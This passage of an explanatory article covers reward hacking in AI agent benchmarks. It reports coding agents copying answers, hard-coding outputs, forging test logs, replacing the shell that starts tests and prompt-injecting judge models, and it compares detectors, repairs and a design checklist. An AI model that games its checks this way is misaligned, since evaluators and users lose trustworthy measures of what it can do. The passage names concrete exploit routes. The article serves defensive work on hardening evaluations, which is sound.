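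Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark, so Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more. The GPT models did not show the same increase, however, and neither Dreadnode nor the UK institute found a clear link between capability and cheating across developers. Cursor also saw more attempts to cheat when its prompt told models to keep working without stopping.

### Honest solves are not the same as ability

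Subtracting the cheated passes gives the share of tasks that a model demonstrably solved by itself. The share it could have solved may be higher, because an agent that copies an answer stops working on the problem. Three cases have figures for both shares.

| Model and benchmark | Original score | Without passes that involved cheating | New run with the shortcut closed or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
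| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | 81.4% | At least 57% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | About 32% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Dreadnode's 23 tasks | 82.6% | 34.8% | 87.0% |

IQuest-Coder-V1 copied the answer in 24.4% of all its runs, so removing those runs leaves a score of 57% if they all passed, and more if some failed. On SWE-bench Pro, removing the 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's passes that were copied leaves a score of 0.37 × 87.1%, or about 32%. But the model scored 73.0% when it could no longer easily find the fixes, so it could probably have solved most of the copied tasks without copying. On Dreadnode's tasks, it solved 8 honestly at baseline and 20 after the standard instruction.

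A solve rate is therefore a low estimate of ability for a model that cheats often. A new run gives a better estimate but can also be wrong, because restricting the internet may block legitimate research and an instruction not to cheat leaves the shortcut open. Developers who cannot repeat a test should publish both the pass rate and the solve rate, but publishing both is still unusual. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at published reports from the seven developers in their study. Four of these developers evaluate cybersecurity ability, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating.

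### Comparing three detectors

*EvilGenie* compares three automatic ways to detect cheating on programming problems. Gabor and colleagues held out up to 30% of each problem's tests and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. They also checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and had judge models read the final code. People reviewed the flagged cases.

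The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty or ambiguous tests that could reject a correct program. The study's tables list 14 runs with cheating, nine of them on the ambiguous problems.

| Detector | Cheating runs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | 4 honest attempts and 3 partial solutions |
| Check for edited test files | 1 of 14 | 5 runs that deleted a test file after passing |
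| GPT-5 as judge (Codex and Claude runs only) | 9 of 11 | 3 |

Held-out tests take few resources to run and need no judge, but they missed half of the cheating runs. Three of the seven missed runs had failed the visible tests, so they did not affect the score. The other four passed every test, and one of them had a correct program. Three partial solutions by Claude Code also passed every test because the tests covered too few cases. Held-out tests are therefore more useful for correcting a score than for counting how often a model tries to cheat.

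The file check found only one cheating run because nearly all the others hard-coded answers without changing the test files. Gemini edited a test file in that run, but its program would have passed the original tests. The five deletions also came after correct solutions. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini had learned to clean up after itself.

GPT-5 did best, but the evidence is limited. Gabor and colleagues report 12 cheating runs by Codex and Claude Code, although their tables add up to 11. GPT-5 found 9 of the 11, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 52% to 95%. On problems with fair tests, it found every case, but there were only four. People did not systematically review unflagged runs, so the totals could omit cheating that all three detectors missed.

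The judges saw only the problem and the final program, which is enough to notice hard-coded answers. But a fix copied from the web can look exactly like one the agent wrote itself, so evaluators need a judge that reads the whole transcript when agents have internet access. Longer and more complex tasks may also produce more false alarms. Gabor and colleagues put GPT-5's false-alarm rate at 1% on their problems and cite METR's figure of 4.6% on its own tasks. At 4.6%, a judge would wrongly flag about 23 of 500 legitimate runs, which people would have to clear by hand.

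## Repairing an evaluation and testing it again

Correcting a published score leaves the flaw in place for the next agent, so the evaluation itself needs repair. Wang and colleagues tested how well repairs worked on the ten benchmarks they had audited with BenchJack. They gave a coding agent each working exploit and the list of flaws, and had it patch the benchmark's code. Almost none of the original exploits worked afterwards. But when they ran BenchJack on the patched versions, it built a new exploit for every benchmark.

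| Benchmark | Tasks passed before patching | Tasks passed by the new exploit | What the new exploit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | A score file that the clean-up missed |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Row identifiers that match public data |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | A program that starts the tests |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Replacement programs too large for the clean-up to delete |
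| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Code in an ordinary project file |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | A library that the agent's code and the scorer share |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Test settings in subfolders |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Checks that run in the agent's sandbox |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Credit for declaring a task impossible |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Loose matching of short answers |

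Only the last four benchmarks in the table fell by more than half.

### Why patches fail in a shared environment

Terminal-Bench gives the agent full administrator rights in a container, then runs its tests in that same container. A patch made the harness print a secret random marker before and after the test results and ignore everything outside the markers, so an agent could no longer forge results elsewhere in the log. But the agent could still replace the shell, the program that starts the tests. The replacement skipped the tests and printed false results between the markers.

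Other repairs failed in similar ways. On SkillsBench, a clean-up step deleted suspicious programs before the tests ran, but it skipped large files to avoid deleting legitimate ones, so the new exploit used larger files. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness began rejecting patches that contained certain configuration files, so the new exploit used a different file that also loads automatically. Each repair blocked one route but left the agent in control of the machine that produced the result.

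Wang and colleagues conclude that patches hold best when the data the scorer reads comes from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. MLE-bench is an exception. Its patch removed the hidden answers from the agent's container, but the test files still contained identifiers from the public Kaggle data, so an agent with internet access could look up the labels.

The result for FrontierSWE may overstate how vulnerable the benchmark is. The team could not download the real task images and used nearly empty ones, so some test scripts stopped before the clean-up step and left the agent's false score in place. Wang and colleagues describe another way to get a false score that works even when the clean-up runs, but they don't report how many tasks it would pass by itself.

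### What a clean audit means

The team repeated the patching and auditing on the four benchmarks that had improved most. After three rounds, BenchJack's exploits passed fewer than 10% of tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. This shows only that BenchJack found no exploit for those two in its last attempt, though Wang and colleagues call them "unhackable".

AgentBench is an example of what an audit can miss. After a patch stopped the original exploit on the database tasks, BenchJack passed 135 operating-system tasks by interfering with checks that run in the agent's own sandbox. Those checks had probably been exploitable from the start.

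A short search can easily miss an exploit. The repair software in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* stops working on a task after three failed attacks. If each attack has a 20% chance of finding an exploit, all three will fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Giving attackers access to the scoring code makes the search more thorough. On one KernelBench task, 49 attacks without access missed an exploit that attackers with access found twice.

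### Keeping honest solutions working

A patch can also lower the hack rate by making a task impossible. One OSWorld patch gives an automatic zero to any task whose expected value comes from the agent's virtual machine, so an honest agent would fail those tasks too. On MLE-bench, a patch requires agents to beat the gold-medal threshold, not just match it. This stopped the exploit in one competition, and Wang and colleagues count it as a success. But the threshold in that competition is the maximum score, so nobody can win gold. The published hack rates don't show how many honest solutions fail because of the patches.

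*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* measured both effects on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The paper's software first moved scoring to a separate sandbox. It ran the reference solution and recorded what changed to decide which files to copy there. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model with access to the scorer's code, then attacked the scorer and repaired the flaws it found, for up to 15 rounds. Finally, the stronger Claude Opus 5 attempted the tasks honestly and also attacked them.

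| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 that passed | Original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Attacks without hints | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Attacks with hints from published exploits | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| Attacks with access to the scoring code | 99% | 96% | 63% |

Separation stopped most attacks that used published exploits, without harming honest agents. It did little against attackers who could read the scoring code, which is often public. These attackers still succeeded 63% of the time after all the repairs, compared with 83% after a single repair based on up to 15 collected attacks, so repeated rounds were worthwhile.

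The software kept a repair only if it passed three checks. A review had to find that the repair didn't weaken or change the task's requirements, every saved honest solution had to pass, and a model had to solve the task again from scratch. Without these checks, only 71% of honest attempts passed at the end. On one task, a repair accepted all 11 saved solutions but left out a file that a new solution needed, and only the fresh attempt exposed the mistake. The earlier version of this software checked its KernelBench repairs with only the reference solution and silently blocked a legitimate way of loading code.

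### Design choices and their costs

These experiments support six design choices, each of which costs something.

| Choice | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score outside the agent's environment | Attacks using published exploits fell from 95% to 18% on Terminal-Bench | The scorer can't inspect running programs |
| Keep reference answers out of reach | MLE-bench moved its answers, but public data still revealed them | Evaluators need private data, which outsiders can't check |
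| Recompute results from the final state | SWE-bench Pro's scorer still relied on a log that the agent's code could alter | Evaluators must write and run independent checks |
| Parse structured output | AgentBench closed its original hole by reading answers only as data | Correct answers in the wrong format fail |
| Limit permissions | SWE-bench Pro cut off the network and made its workspace read-only | Agents can't install packages or do legitimate research |
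| Treat judged text as data | WebArena now marks, shortens and filters the text it sends to its judge | Long honest answers lose their endings |

Separate scoring should come first, because the other measures are easy to undo on a machine the agent controls. Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, offers separate scoring as an option. According to its documentation, the scorer can check only copied files, so each task has to save everything the scorer needs. A task that requires a working web server needs a different kind of check, such as sending requests to the server from outside.

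To recompute a result, the scorer runs its own tests on the agent's final files instead of reading a report of earlier tests. SWE-bench Pro moved closer to this by taking its test-log parser out of the container, but the log still came from inside the container.

Wang and colleagues attribute SWE-bench Pro's lower hack rate (23%, compared with 80% on SWE-bench Verified) to its stricter design. This comparison makes the design look more effective than it is, because the new exploit works only on Python projects and 465 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks use other languages. The exploit passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks, or 64%. However, the patches did stop the original exploits in the other languages.

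NetArena's patched scorer removed dangerous functions but still ran the agent's code in its own process. That code could still alter a library the scorer used to compare answers, and 69% of tasks passed as a result. AgentBench instead stopped running answers as code and treated them as data, and the original exploit has not worked since.

There is weaker evidence that the measures to protect the judge work. BenchJack's next exploit on WebArena didn't use the judge, but loose string matching was easier to exploit, so this result doesn't show that the measures worked. In RobustJudge's tests, marking an answer's boundaries stopped almost no attacks, so a fixed rule should replace the judge wherever a rule can grade the answer.

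### One group of the Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues' Agent-Eval Checklist covers these choices with 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups: isolation (6 questions), input handling (4), judge models (5), scoring (5), evaluation logic (3), permissions (5) and adversarial testing (2).

Take an invented benchmark called ReceiptBench, with 200 tasks in which an agent adds up expense receipts and saves the totals in a file. A script in the agent's container then compares the file with stored answers. The isolation questions produce these findings:

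| Question, in short | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does scoring run outside the agent's container? | No | Move the script to a new container |
| Are the reference answers missing from the agent's files? | No, they are in the next folder | Store them only in the new container |
| Are the scripts and tests read-only? | No | Make them read-only in the new container |
| Does the scorer copy the agent's work out before inspecting it? | No | Copy the totals file and nothing else |
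| Does the scorer verify its own scripts before running them? | No | Compare them with the released version |
| If sharing is unavoidable, do user accounts keep the agent out? | Not needed after the move | None |

Adding the second container fixes most of the group. But if 20 of the tasks also ask the agent to leave an expense form running on a web page, copying files would not capture the running form. The scorer could instead submit test receipts to the form from its own container, which keeps the two containers separate.

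A "yes" on the checklist shows only that a protection exists, so ReceiptBench's designers should also test whether each one works. For example, an agent told to find the reference answers should be unable to, and the run should stop if the scoring script has been changed. The patched SkillsBench had several protections of this kind, but BenchJack got past them on 79 of 88 tasks.

### How stricter checks changed CVE-Bench

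Zhu and colleagues' older Agentic Benchmark Checklist led to a repair with a measured effect. *CVE-Bench* (2025) introduced 40 tasks in which agents attack web applications that have known, severe vulnerabilities. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes how Zhu, Kellermann and Kang used the checklist to revise the benchmark.

In one kind of attack, the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The scorer checked only whether anything had contacted the server. In a trial run, an agent using GPT-4o kept passing a task that seemed too difficult for it, and the developers discovered that it was contacting the server directly. The server now accepts traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

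The other main fix concerns attacks that extract information from a database by making it pause. The scorer checked the database log for a pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of the query that never ran. Agents now have to retrieve data from a particular column. The fix affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

These figures can't be percentage-point changes in the overall score, because three tasks are only 7.5% of the benchmark and nine are 22.5%. They probably describe success on the affected kinds of attack. If so, the two fixes together lower an agent's overall score by at most about 8 points (0.10 × 3/40 + 0.325 × 9/40 ≈ 0.08). Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33%, which seems to be the larger figure rounded.

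The new version also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success. The containers now generate their secrets when they start, so a model can't have memorised them. Evaluators can set the random seed to reproduce a run.

### Keeping the flawed scorer for regression tests

A later code change can bring back an old flaw. Programmers guard against this with regression tests, which rerun cases that failed before after every change. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a testbed called djinn, which suggests a way to do the same for scorers. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn's roughly 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own deliberately flawed scorer, and a secure scorer checks the same answers. The difference between the two scores is called the reward gap.

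After repairing a scorer, a benchmark's maintainers can keep the old version for testing. They should also save the exploit, which the repaired scorer must reject, and several different honest solutions, which it must accept.

A reward gap can appear even when a model didn't cheat. EleutherAI found that many of its gaps came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed scorer's weak tests had missed. The average gap can also hide how often the two scorers disagree. Suppose the old scorer passes 300 of 500 saved answers and the repaired one passes 280, a gap of four points. The repaired scorer may have rejected 20 answers that used to pass, or it may have rejected 35 and accepted 15 that used to fail. Maintainers should count and read both the newly rejected and the newly accepted answers, since some of the rejected ones may be correct.

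Saved exploits test only for flaws that someone has already found. EleutherAI trained models on 13 of its exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Maintainers can test a repair in a similar way by hiding some known exploits from whoever writes it and running them afterwards.

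### Whether several judges are safer than one

A benchmark that needs a judge model may be safer with several. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) recommends committees of different models, which reduced the success rate of prompt injection by 20 to 47 percentage points compared with single judges. Al Masoud and colleagues describe committees of seven models that cut the success rate to as little as 10% to 19%, while attacks got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time.

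A majority vote helps only if most attacks fail against most judges. An attack that fools each of seven judges 40% of the time, independently, fools the majority 29% of the time. At 60%, it fools the majority 71% of the time, more often than it fools a single judge.

Like safety judges, judges of ordinary answers tend to share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

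effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When the judges all agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

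Kohli's comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because an evaluator without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel still beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average.

Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that five votes from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with 50% if the errors were independent.

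These findings are compatible, because an attack tuned to one model's quirks may fail on another even if both misgrade the same honest answers. A committee is therefore worth using when contestants have a reason to attack the judge. For ordinary grading, evaluators gain more by using human labels to choose the best judge. They can add a second judge and have people read the answers on which the two disagree, as long as people also check a sample of those on which the judges agree.

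### Releasing the repaired version

Before release, maintainers should run an agent that does nothing and another that declares every task impossible. Neither should earn credit on a task that an agent can solve. OSWorld's patch required agents to take several actions before declaring a task impossible, but BenchJack's new exploit got around this by waiting first. Requiring evidence that the task was impossible would have worked better.

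After the evaluation is patched, a hostile agent should try to exploit it. The agent needs the same tools and permissions as a normal agent, plus read access to the scoring code. It should use a different model from the one that wrote the patches, since two copies of a model may overlook the same flaw. The release notes should include the attacking model, the number of attempts and the results.

Every change to a task, scorer or environment needs a new version number and an entry in a public change log. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and fixed 19, with details in each task's change log. Two of the eight had public solutions, and the latest models always solved another two. Removing even easy tasks changes scores. If two tasks that every agent passes were removed from a set of 100, an agent that had passed 80 would drop from 80% to 79.6% (78 of 98).

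Readers can misinterpret CVE-Bench scores if they overlook the version. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with at most 10% for the best agent in the original study under similar conditions. OpenAI used version 1.0, without the stricter checks, and only 34 of the 40 tasks. Version 2.1 changed the rules again and no longer accepts a file upload as proof of a successful attack. The 90% therefore can't be compared with a score on the current version, though the model is surely much better than the agents of 2025.

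Rescoring old results shows how much of a change in scores comes from the repair. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May that version 2.1 had fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. *Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, because many of the old tasks had marked correct work as wrong, but the ranking barely changed (correlation 0.958).

If only the scorer has changed, maintainers can run the new scorer on saved outputs. If the task or its environment has changed, they have to run the agents again. Maintainers should also save a judge's raw answers, including any that the software failed to read. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But their software had replaced unreadable verdicts with a default verdict without recording how often, so they couldn't tell how much of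 the gain came from the debate.

A leaderboard also needs a check on new entries. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* says that an agent will review every passing run for reward hacking and that submitters can challenge its findings. The maintainers plan to publish this reviewer so that submitters can test their runs first, but this also lets a dishonest submitter adjust a hack until the reviewer misses it. Human reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the runs it clears.

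If nobody saved a model's outputs and the model is no longer available, its result should stay on the leaderboard for the old version.
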